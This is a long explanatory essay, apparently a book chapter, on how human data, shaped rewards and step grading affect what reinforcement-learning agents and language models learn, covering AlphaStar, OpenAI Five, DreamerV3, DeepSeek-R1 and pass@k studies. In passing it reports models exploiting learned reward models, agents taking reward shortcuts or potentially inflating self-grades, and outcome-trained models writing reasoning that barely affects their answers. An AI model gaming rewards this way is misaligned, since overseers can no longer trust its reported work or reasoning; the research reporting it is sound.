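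AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, used human games to deal with this problem. Its policy first learned to copy human play from 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players. It then trained on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. After this supervised stage, AlphaStar was already better than 84% of ranked players.

The agent then learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Throughout this stage, it also received a penalty whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the original policy trained on human play, so human play remained part of its objective.

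The researchers also used human strategies as goals. From each recorded game, they extracted a summary of the player's strategy, including the first 20 units and buildings the player made. They sometimes gave the agent one of these summaries and rewarded it for following a similar plan. At other times, including when it played people online, they let it choose its own strategy.

Vinyals and colleagues tested each use of human data in a simpler setting, with one map and the same race on both sides. On their scale, a program that never acts has a rating of 0, the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent has 418, and its "Elite" opponent has 603.

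| How the agent used human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 149 |
| Copying only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the copied policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies as goals as well | 1,540 |

These results are the strongest counter-example to the critics' argument among the systems described here. Without human games, the agent was far worse than the "Very Easy" opponent. Reinforcement learning alone added only 84 points to the policy copied from human play, and penalising departures from human play added another 380. If the critics were right, that penalty should have held the agent back. Vinyals and colleagues explain that it kept the agent exploring a wide variety of strategies instead of abandoning those it couldn't yet use well.

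The test has limits. The agent without human data might have improved with more training or a better way to explore. The researchers also measured strength against other AlphaStar agents, most of which had learned from human games, and an agent with an unusual style might do worse against them than against other opponents. But a rating of 149 is so low that the choice of opponents can hardly explain the whole gap.

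DeepMind gave the full system another source of variety by training AlphaStar in a league with "exploiter" agents, which looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. In the simpler setting, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. The exploiters also started from human play, so the league supplemented the human examples. The final agents were better than 99.8% of ranked players, far above the average level of the games they had learned from.

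The paper doesn't count how many of AlphaStar's strategies were new to people, but it gives one example of human data narrowing what the agent did. AlphaStar could select groups of units anywhere on the map and target places outside its camera view more accurately than a person can. It didn't seem to take advantage of these abilities, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to its training on human games. This suited their aim of a fair contest, but in another task such abilities might have made a better strategy possible.

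### The cost of departing from human play

A simple version of the penalty shows how it can preserve some strategies and suppress others. Suppose an agent makes a single choice. Action a has a return of R(a), and people choose it with probability h(a). The agent looks for the probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ π(a) R(a) − β Σ π(a) log[π(a) / h(a)]

The first sum is the agent's average return. The second is the KL divergence between its choices and people's, the same kind of measure that on-policy distillation uses. The number β sets how much the agreement with people counts. The best solution makes π(a) proportional to

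h(a) × exp(R(a)/β)

so the agent starts from what people do and shifts towards actions with higher returns.

Suppose that in the warehouse, 99% of recorded trips used the door and 1% used the hatch. The hatch is the better route, returning 0.656 compared with 0.478 for the door. With β = 0.02, the best policy uses the hatch about 99% of the time. With β = 0.1, it uses the hatch only about 6% of the time. The two routes are equally likely when β is about 0.039. More training won't change these figures.

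If the recordings contained no trips through the hatch, h would be 0 and any use of the hatch would carry an infinite penalty. A neural network rarely gives an action a probability of exactly 0, but a very low probability has a similar effect. If the network gave the hatch a probability of one in a million, β would have to be below about 0.013 for the robot to use the hatch more often than the door.

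On the other hand, the penalty ensures that the best policy gives some probability to everything that people do. If the hatch looked useless after a few failed attempts, its probability might become tiny but would stay above zero. This kind of penalty is therefore most useful when good strategies already appear somewhere in the human data and the agent needs time to learn how to carry them out. That seems to describe StarCraft II well, but not the new joseki variations in Go.

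### Rewards and scripts in OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players, each controlling one character, try to destroy each other's main building. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) argued that supervised systems can only be as good as their training data, whereas self-play produces better data as the agent improves. The company therefore trained its five-player system, OpenAI Five, by self-play rather than by having it copy recorded games. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0 and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

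Human knowledge entered the Dota 2 system through its rewards. A game lasts about 20,000 steps, and in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) say that rewarding intermediate results was important for successful training. They wrote the reward function at the start of the project, based on what team members knew about the game, and made only small changes afterwards.

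| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Damaging the enemy's main building | Up to 5 |
| Destroying a tower, shrine or barracks | 2.25 to 6 |
| Unlocking much stronger computer-controlled troops | 4 |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a hero | 5 |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit |
| Spending gold | 0.0006 per unit |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point |
| Recovering all health, or all mana (used for spells) | 2, or 0.75 |
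| Killing one of your own troops to deny the enemy the reward | 0.15 |
| Striking the final blow on an enemy troop | −0.16 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Losing the courier that delivers items | −2 |
| Being in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 per second |

Despite the penalties for killing enemies, the total reward for a kill is positive because a kill also brings gold and experience. The penalties reduce that total to what the designers considered a sensible level.

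The intermediate rewards were large compared with the reward of 5 for winning. At the start of a game, a hero that gained 834 units of gold would receive slightly more than 5, before other adjustments. Berner and colleagues shrank every reward except the one for winning or losing as the game went on, multiplying it by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. After half an hour, the same gold would bring about 1.1. They also subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so the two teams couldn't both gain by collecting rewards, and they gradually made heroes share more of their rewards with teammates.

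Berner and colleagues modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping but note that its guarantee doesn't apply. The rewards could therefore favour a policy that wins less often. The system's policy was very good at winning, but a different reward might have led to a better one.

Hand-written scripts controlled the system's courier, the order in which its heroes bought items and improved their abilities, and which items they kept ready to use. The designers added some random changes to purchases and abilities during training. They also restricted the game to 17 of its 117 heroes and left out a few items. They believed that the agent could eventually do better without the scripts, but they stopped removing them once it was beating the best human players.

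When the designers removed a script and gave the agent control of a new action, it sometimes quickly learned never to use the action, so it didn't discover the rare situations in which the action helped. It might also use the action worse than the script had, then change the rest of its play to cope. The designers had more success when they introduced new actions in a small share of games and slowly increased that share.

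One restriction was meant to increase variety. In each training game, the designers randomly assigned heroes to parts of the map and penalised them for leaving before a randomly chosen time. This forced the agent to practise situations it might otherwise have avoided.

### Dota 2 with a reward only for winning or losing

OpenAI (2018) trained an agent to play one-against-one Dota 2 with rewards only for winning or losing, without the intermediate rewards. It reported that this agent learned about ten times more slowly and reached a rating of 70, which the company described as semi-professional level, compared with 90 for its best agent.

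Berner and colleagues later repeated the test with full teams. They used a separate rating scale, on which random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8 points means winning 80% of games. The agent rewarded only for the result reached 155, while a hand-written program that could defeat beginners scored about 105. The agent needed much more experience than one with the usual rewards. It was also less effective early in each game, but it had learned to coordinate fights near the end. The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scored 254, after far more training than either agent in this test.

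So the intermediate rewards weren't necessary for learning to play reasonably well. But they saved a great deal of training, and OpenAI might not have been able to afford to reach championship level without them. The small test can't show whether an agent trained without them would eventually have caught up or found better strategies.

Even with shaped rewards, the agent could still learn behaviour that nobody had rewarded. OpenAI had used a special reward to teach its one-against-one agent creep blocking, in which a player stands in front of their own computer-controlled troops to slow them down. Later, a team member went on holiday and left a two-against-two agent training, and it learned creep blocking without any such reward.

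Human players already knew about creep blocking, but some of the agents' tactics were less familiar. OpenAI Five moved heroes around the map more often than people do, and it gave early gold and experience to supporting heroes, whom human teams usually don't prioritise. A professional commentator quoted by OpenAI said the one-against-one agent's faster style changed how people played that version of the game. Berner and colleagues think the shaped reward probably influenced OpenAI Five's playing style, so some of its unusual tactics may be side effects of the reward rather than better ways to win.

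### Diamonds in Minecraft

To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player normally has to collect wood, make tools to mine stone and iron, and make an iron pickaxe. Random play is extremely unlikely to complete this sequence. The MineRL diamond contests, held from 2019 to 2021, challenged researchers to build agents that could learn it and supplied recordings of expert players. Early approaches to the task relied on such recordings and on hand-designed curricula.

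*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without either kind of help. It learns a model of its world that predicts the results of its actions, then practises on sequences that the model generates. Each sequence lasts only 16 steps, so the agent also learns to estimate the rewards that come later. In the same test, the other algorithms got no further than the iron pickaxe. DreamerV3 used the same settings for Minecraft as for more than 150 other tasks, so its designers hadn't tuned the learning algorithm for this game.

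However, DreamerV3 received rewards for milestones on the way to the diamond, though these were rare, and Hafner and colleagues describe the task as having sparse rewards. The result shows that an agent can find a diamond without human recordings or hand-made stages of training, but not that it would have done so if only the diamond had earned a reward.

These milestones are less likely to rule out a good strategy than the warehouse bonus for using the door. An agent needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond, so rewarding the pickaxe mostly rewards a step the task requires anyway. The reward doesn't specify where to look for iron or how to dig for it.

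*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, a later version that again used human recordings, this time to replace experience the agent couldn't collect. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds without practising in the game. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey since updated to cover Dreamer 4, the agent learned its model of the game from 2,500 hours of human play. Its policy began by copying people, then improved through reinforcement learning inside the model. This approach is useful when practice is slow or dangerous. But the model may badly predict the results of actions that nobody in the recordings tried, so the agent could miss a good strategy or learn one that fails in the real game.

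### Tool use in hide-and-seek

Competition can also lead to complicated behaviour without a list of milestones. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The agents' only objective was to do well at the game. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers then learned to use ramps to get over obstacles.

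Baker and colleagues identified six phases of strategy, each of which pressured the other team to adapt. The agents thus created increasingly difficult tasks for each other, much as AlphaStar's exploiters did for the main agents. Baker's agents also learned skills more relevant to people than those learned by agents rewarded for exploring.

The designers of hide-and-seek chose the objects but didn't need to specify these strategies. The game is therefore good evidence that a simple reward can produce unplanned tool use when the environment contains useful tools and an opponent keeps creating new reasons to use them.

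### Starting points, targets and limits

Human knowledge that serves only as a starting point doesn't change which policy scores best, and later training can replace it. AlphaGo Master started from human games and became much stronger than any person. But early training can have lasting effects. OpenAI Five learned over ten months while its designers repeatedly changed the game, the network and the rewards. Berner and colleagues then trained a new agent from scratch on the final design, using about a fifth of the computation, and it won more than 98% of its games against the original. The original had stopped improving at a lower level, perhaps because of what it had learned under the earlier designs.

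Knowledge used as a target influences the agent throughout training, so it matters whether the target can conflict with the task. A prediction of who will own each point in Go is either right or wrong. A reward for gold in Dota 2 can favour collecting gold when attacking would be better. AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play could also have favoured weaker moves, but in the tests its benefit for exploration was much larger than any such harm.

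A limit rules out some policies, but it can sometimes improve what an agent learns within a fixed amount of training. Vinyals and colleagues capped how many actions AlphaStar could take per minute to make its matches with people fair. When they raised the cap, performance fell. They suggest that more of the agent's training may have gone into refining its control of individual units and less into learning different strategies.

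The same kind of knowledge can be used in more than one of these ways. Both AlphaStar and OpenAI Five used human ideas about what to build or buy first. AlphaStar received rewards for following many different human plans, but it could abandon them if another plan won more often. OpenAI Five had to follow a fixed list of purchases in its matches, so it couldn't have discovered a better order, however long it trained.

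## Rewarding each step or only the answer in language models

Like the designers of game-playing systems, developers who train language models to solve problems can choose between an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, and process rewards, which grade the steps of the solution. Process rewards give the model more information about each attempt, but someone has to decide what counts as a good step. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model without grading its steps, because it suspected that human ideas about reasoning would hold the model back. Other researchers have found that grading steps or sub-tasks improves results, mostly in small models.

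### Four answers to one problem

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. One of the paper's models calculated that he uses 6 a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get 12. The answer is right, but the second step makes no sense. An outcome reward gives this response full marks, while a process reward gives credit only for the first step.

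Developers often turn these rewards into changes in the model with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares several responses to the same question:

1. The model writes a group of responses.
2. A program or another model gives each response a reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm calculates each response's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/s, where m is the mean reward in the group and s is the standard deviation.
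4. Training makes every token in a response more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

The algorithm also limits how much each update can change the model. Once a probability has changed by a set factor, the algorithm stops rewarding further change until the model has written new responses. It also penalises the KL divergence from a reference model, much as AlphaStar's training penalised departures from human play.

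In the process version, a grader scores every step, and the algorithm normalizes each score by subtracting the mean of all step scores in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later steps, so tokens in an early step are also rewarded or penalized for the steps that follow.

Suppose a model writes four responses to the mask problem, and the grader gives each step a score of 1 if that step and all earlier steps are correct, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the resulting advantages.

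| Response | Outcome reward, both steps | Process reward, first step | Process reward, second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 3 = 6 a day, so 6 × 2 = 12 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 × 3 = 6 a day, "2 days in a day", so 12 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 × 3 = 6 a day, so 6 in two days | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 + 3 = 5 a day, so 5 × 2 = 10 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The outcome reward encourages the garbled solution as much as the sound one, and it discourages the third response's correct first step. The process reward encourages only the sound solution, but it treats the garbled response, which has the right answer, exactly like the third, which has the wrong one. If the grader had marked down a valid but unfamiliar step, training would have discouraged a correct solution too.

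Outcome rewards have a different weakness. If every response in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the reward, like the warehouse robot before it first finds an exit. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 responses in a group will fail about 85% of the time. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that every response from a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed on 46% of the problems in one standard set and 83% in a harder set. After one pass through the training problems, the figures were still 40% and 78%.

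### Early comparisons of the two rewards

Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches on school maths problems. Their process-based model learned to copy full solutions written by people. Their outcome-based model started with five worked examples, then repeatedly generated 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those that reached the right answer.

The two models gave wrong answers about equally often, 22.3% of the time for the process-based model and 23.5% for the outcome-based one. But among solutions with correct answers, 11.4% of the process-based model's contained a wrong step, compared with 19.8% of the outcome-based model's. These last two figures are uncertain because the people checking the steps often disagreed. The outcome-based model needed far less labelling, a few tokens for each answer instead of hundreds for each solution.

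Uesato and colleagues observe that supervised learning tends to be process-based and reinforcement learning outcome-based, much as the critics assume. They expect outcome rewards to lead models to strategies that people struggle to understand, and process rewards to favour steps that people understand. In chip design, for example, a developer can reward low power consumption without knowing how to arrange the chip, but needs expert knowledge to grade each step. Reasoning that is hard to follow isn't necessarily new, however, since the model that wrote "2 days in a day" was doing ordinary arithmetic and describing it badly.

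For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human judgements of individual solution steps and trained a process reward model to predict them. The model scores a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is correct, so three steps rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give a score of about 0.41. Selecting the highest-scoring of many solutions to each problem gave a correct one for 78.2% of 500 competition problems, a higher rate than majority voting or a reward model trained on final answers achieved.

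However, Lightman and colleagues didn't use these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their result shows that step grades are good for choosing between solutions, but it doesn't show how they affect exploration. Labellers also had to judge whether each step was reasonable, and could mark a valid step as neutral if it seemed a poor suggestion. They might easily mark a valid step that way if the method was unfamiliar to them.

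*DeepSeekMath* used step scores for training. A model with 1.3 billion parameters did better with process rewards than with outcome rewards, although a learned reward model supplied the scores in both cases. A year later, DeepSeek stopped using learned reward models for reasoning tasks.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) bases its different approach on the hypothesis that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". Developers usually train a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped that stage and applied GRPO directly to its base model, which had learned only to predict text.

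The reward had two equally weighted parts. One checked the answer against a reference or ran the model's code on a set of tests. The other checked that the model had written its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections, but neither part assessed the reasoning itself.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models, whether they graded outcomes or steps, because it had seen language models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have required a lot of computation and complicated training.

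During training, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. It reached 86.7% when it gave the most common answer from 16 attempts. Both results were well above the human competitors' average. Its responses also became much longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. Partway through training, it suddenly began using "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

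The training allowed R1-Zero to move a long way from its starting point. The penalty for departing from the reference model was small, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. Because the penalty measured distance from the model's own recent behaviour, it limited how fast the model changed more than how far it could go. AlphaStar's penalty, by contrast, always measured distance from human play.

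The result shows that a model can become very good at competition maths without step grades or a separate stage of copying worked solutions. It doesn't show that the model learned without human examples, since DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model had seen a large amount of mathematical reasoning on web pages, including many answers written by OpenAI's models. In this respect R1-Zero is more like AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, than AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play. Checking one's work is also a familiar human habit. According to DeepSeek, written solutions often leave out the checking, so a model that copies them may not learn to do it. Whether training gave R1-Zero any strategies that the base model lacked is a separate question.

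### What DeepSeek added back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and at answering open-ended questions. To make a more useful product, DeepSeek trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, in four stages:

1. Supervised training on thousands of R1-Zero's own correct solutions, after people and a language model had rewritten them in a conversational style.
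2. Reinforcement learning with the answer and format rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
3. More supervised training, on reasoning and on other tasks such as writing.
4. More reinforcement learning, with learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on general questions.

DeepSeek used the learned reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. The helpfulness model scored only each response's final summary, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning.

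The table shows scores from *DeepSeek-R1* for R1-Zero and for R1 at three points in its training.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after stage 1 | R1 after stage 2 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese school maths olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
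| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

After the first stage, R1 scored 59.0 on AIME. It had not yet done any reinforcement learning of its own, and DeepSeek attributes the low score to the small number of examples, so the score is not strong evidence that human-styled reasoning does harm. The scores after stage 2 are a fairer comparison. R1 was still behind R1-Zero in maths and science, which fits the hypothesis, but well ahead in programming. The language reward and any difference in the amount of training may also have affected these results. By the end, R1 was slightly ahead on AIME but still nine points behind on the Chinese olympiad.

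The language reward was the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly reduced performance, but kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. As with the larger door bonus in the warehouse, the policy that earns the most reward may not be the one that does the task best.

Outcome rewards can also leave a model writing reasoning that it hardly uses. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut off a model's reasoning at successive points and measured how much the probability of its answer changed. After they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks using outcome rewards, the reasoning mattered less to the answer on 19 of them. On tasks where the reasoning ended up mattering very little, a model trained to answer without reasoning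 did about as well. Strange-looking reasoning is therefore weak evidence of a new strategy, since the model may not be using it.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies: a small amount of supervised training on good reasoning before reinforcement learning, and an extra reward for reasoning that influenced the answer and that another model could follow. The extra reward didn't reduce accuracy, so making reasoning more useful to people doesn't always hurt performance the way it did for DeepSeek.

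### Step rewards for a small model

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used GRPO with different rewards to train a model with only 0.5 billion parameters on school maths problems. The process reward was the proportion of steps that matched a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

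| Reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% |
| Outcome only | 53.75% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% |
| Process only | 63.73% |

The process reward clearly helped this model find more correct answers. But matching steps to a reference is close to imitation. Suppose the reference for the mask problem is 2 × 3 = 6, then 6 × 2 = 12. A model could instead work out that each of Tyrion's daily outings uses 2 × 2 = 4 masks over two days, so three outings use 4 × 3 = 12. This solution is equally valid and would get the full outcome reward, but its 4 doesn't match the reference, so it gets a process reward of 0.5 instead of 1.

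The experiment also wasn't suited to finding new strategies. The problems need only a few steps of arithmetic, a very small model has little ability to invent alternatives, and accuracy doesn't show how many different methods the model uses. The process reward didn't clearly improve the model's reasoning either. Palandye and colleagues checked solutions to 45 problems and found that 22% of the process-trained model's were logically sound, compared with 40% of the outcome-trained model's, yet they describe the process-trained model's solutions as more valid. The process-trained model's solutions also differed more in length from the reference solutions.

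A learned grader can score steps without comparing them with a single reference, but it can still misjudge unfamiliar steps. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels in Lightman and colleagues' data are incorrect. Agrawal and colleagues found that step graders were fairly reliable on a standard set of maths problems but gave low scores to many correct solutions of harder problems. When they trained a model directly on combined step scores, the scores rose but the number of correct answers didn't.

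Their own method, VeriGate, uses step scores only when every response in a group has failed. When at least one response succeeds and another fails, it uses only the outcome reward. The model therefore gets guidance when it has nothing else to learn from, and the grader can't override a correct answer. The grader can still affect which solution the model finds first, just as the door bonus did in the warehouse. They report average accuracy gains of about 20% and 12% for two small models.

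A model may not need human judgements of individual steps to learn to grade them. Uesato and colleagues had found that a reward model trained only on final answers agreed more with human step labels than with its own training labels. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to judge whole solutions and label their steps, but rewarded it only for its overall verdict. Its score at finding the first wrong step rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A different model trained on human step labels scored 56.5. Outcome rewards can produce step grades with less human input, although those grades could still be wrong about new methods.

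An ordinary program can also check some steps. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each building block of a solution has a declared type, and a program checks that the block's output fits that type. This rules out steps that don't fit together, but doesn't require the solution to resemble a human one.

### Dividing the reward between sub-tasks

Outcome rewards are especially uninformative in long tasks that need several skills. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts at a science experiment in a text-based world, both with a reward of 0.4. In one, the agent fails to gather everything it needs. In the other, it gathers the right items but misinterprets the results. Ordinary GRPO gives both attempts the same advantage, so it can't encourage what the agent did well within an attempt while discouraging what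 it did badly.

Their method starts with a fixed list of sub-tasks for each environment. The list for the science tasks includes breaking the experiment into smaller goals, identifying the necessary objects and reasoning scientifically. After each attempt, the agent grades itself from 1 to 5 on every sub-task and names the step that mattered most for each. If attempt i earned a total reward Rᵢ and a grade gᵢₖ on sub-task k, that sub-task's share is

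rᵢₖ = Rᵢ(gᵢₖ − 1) / Σⱼ(gᵢⱼ − 1)

where the sum is over all the sub-tasks. If every grade is 1, the sub-tasks share the reward equally.

Suppose there are only two sub-tasks, gathering and interpreting. In one attempt, the agent gathers well and interprets badly. It might score itself 5 for gathering and 1 for interpreting, so gathering gets the whole 0.4 and interpreting gets nothing. In the other attempt, the shares are reversed. Each sub-task's average share is 0.2, so in the first attempt gathering has an advantage of +0.2 and interpreting has −0.2. The algorithm multiplies each advantage by a fixed weight for the sub-task and applies the result most strongly around the step that the agent named.

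The shares always add up to the reward from the environment. Terzolo and colleagues imposed this rule because the agent grades itself. If high grades could increase the total, the agent could learn to inflate its grades instead of doing the task. But when an attempt earns nothing, there is no reward to divide, so grades alone can't help an agent that never succeeds. To produce more successes, the method has the agent reflect on some of its worst attempts and try again from the point it identifies as the mistake.

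The rule also doesn't always preserve the ranking of attempts, because some sub-tasks have larger weights than others. In the science tasks, breaking the experiment into goals has a weight of 0.20 and exploring efficiently has a weight of 0.10. In an extreme case, an attempt that earns 0.5, all credited to exploring, counts for 0.05, while one that earns 0.4, all credited to setting goals, counts for 0.08. Training would then favour the less successful attempt, which equal weights would prevent.

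Terzolo and colleagues tested the method on a model with 4 billion parameters. The method scored 11.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO on the science tasks and 9.8 points higher at crossing a grid with hidden dangers. It brought no clear gain in answering questions that needed several facts from Wikipedia or in writing research reports. They attribute the difference to the tasks. In the science tasks, agents often did well on some sub-tasks and badly on others, and the decisive steps were spread over a long attempt. The question-answering and report-writing tasks were short and had less of this variation.

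The gains may not come entirely from dividing the reward, because the agents also learned from their successful retries. On the grid, each training step took 2.4 times as long as with ordinary GRPO, so the agents also had more computation. The margins of error don't cover the variation between training runs.

Sub-tasks used this way restrict the agent less than the two fixed sub-tasks in the warehouse. The list for the grid includes "Finding a safe route to the goal" but doesn't specify the route, and any attempt that reaches the goal keeps its full reward. However, Terzolo and colleagues needed several tries to write a useful list for each environment. They also changed the science reward to block shortcuts. For example, an agent could earn partial credit for sorting objects without testing them, so they cut the score to a quarter when a task required an experiment and the agent hadn't done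 one. They measured the agents' scores but didn't measure how varied the strategies were.

### Hand-designed strategies in competitive programming

Designers can also add their knowledge after training, by specifying how to choose among the model's answers. OpenAI compared this approach with further reinforcement learning in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

OpenAI trained a version of its o1 model, called o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The company's researchers designed a contest strategy that divided each problem into its separately scored parts and had the model write 10,000 programs for each part. The strategy then grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. The later o3 model had much more reinforcement learning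 and didn't use this strategy.

| System | Rating on Codeforces, a contest website | 2024 olympiad score with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi without the full strategy | 1807 | 156 (random choice of programs) |
| o1-ioi with the full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

The hand-designed strategy helped o1-ioi considerably, but o3 did much better without it. o3 also learned to write a slow but simple program and compare its outputs with those of a faster one, which resembles part of the hand-designed strategy. This was a rediscovery, since competitive programmers already test their code this way.

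The results fit Sutton's account of built-in knowledge helping at first and then being outperformed by methods that use more computation. But they don't show that the strategy held o1-ioi back, since the strategy only selected from programs the model had already written. The comparison also wasn't controlled. The version of o3 in the olympiad test had newer training data, and OpenAI still used a simple rule to choose 50 of o3's 1,024 programs for each problem, preferring those on which the model had used the most computation. OpenAI didn't report how o3 would have done with the full strategy.

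Later teams also gained from such strategies. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used grouping and ranking to reach gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad with a model anyone can download. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a system for the 2025 and 2026 olympiads that combines supervised training on generated solutions, reinforcement learning on the results of running the code, and a designed procedure for improving programs over several rounds.

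## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new strategies

The critics assume that an agent left to itself will discover new strategies, as AlphaGo Zero did starting from random play. But a language model has already learned to predict a vast amount of human text before reinforcement learning begins, and the training might only make it better at selecting strategies it already has. If so, the model wouldn't discover new strategies even if designers stopped helping it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large gains don't rule this out, because they show only that correct answers became more frequent.

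### Counting the problems a model can solve

Researchers usually study this question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is right, averaged over a set of problems. This is ordinary accuracy when k is 1, but for large k it measures the share of problems the model can solve in a practical number of attempts.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 40% of its attempts and the second in 2%. Its pass@1 is 21%. After training, the model solves the first problem in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second, so its pass@1 rises to 45%. But in 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve the first and has a 99.4% chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 99.7%, compared with 50% for the trained model. The base model scores higher whenever both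 models get at least five attempts per problem.

This could easily happen by accident. With eight sampled answers to each problem, the model would usually learn nothing from the second problem, while every update from the first changes the same model.

To estimate pass@k, researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If one answer in four is right, half of the possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%.

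### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how models did on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds.

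In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition maths problems and tested it on both those problems and new ones.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
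| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning more than quadrupled accuracy on the training problems, but slightly reduced the share of problems the model could solve at least once. On the 2024 AIME, a school maths contest, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

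A model can also reach the right number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that the base model rarely got right. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems in a school maths set and to 5 of 6 from the AIME. It also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

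By contrast, training a small model on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 raised its pass@k well above that of its base model. This result counts against the critics, because imitating another model expanded what the small model could do, while reinforcement learning with an outcome reward did not. However, the strategies were new only to the small model, since DeepSeek-R1 already used them.

Yue and colleagues suggest that the base model's knowledge both enables and limits exploration. A random move in Go is still playable, but a response far from what the base model tends to write is usually nonsense and gets no reward. Training therefore mostly strengthens what the model could already write. Adding a penalty for departing from the starting model left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. By contrast, a similar penalty had helped AlphaStar keep a variety of strategies.

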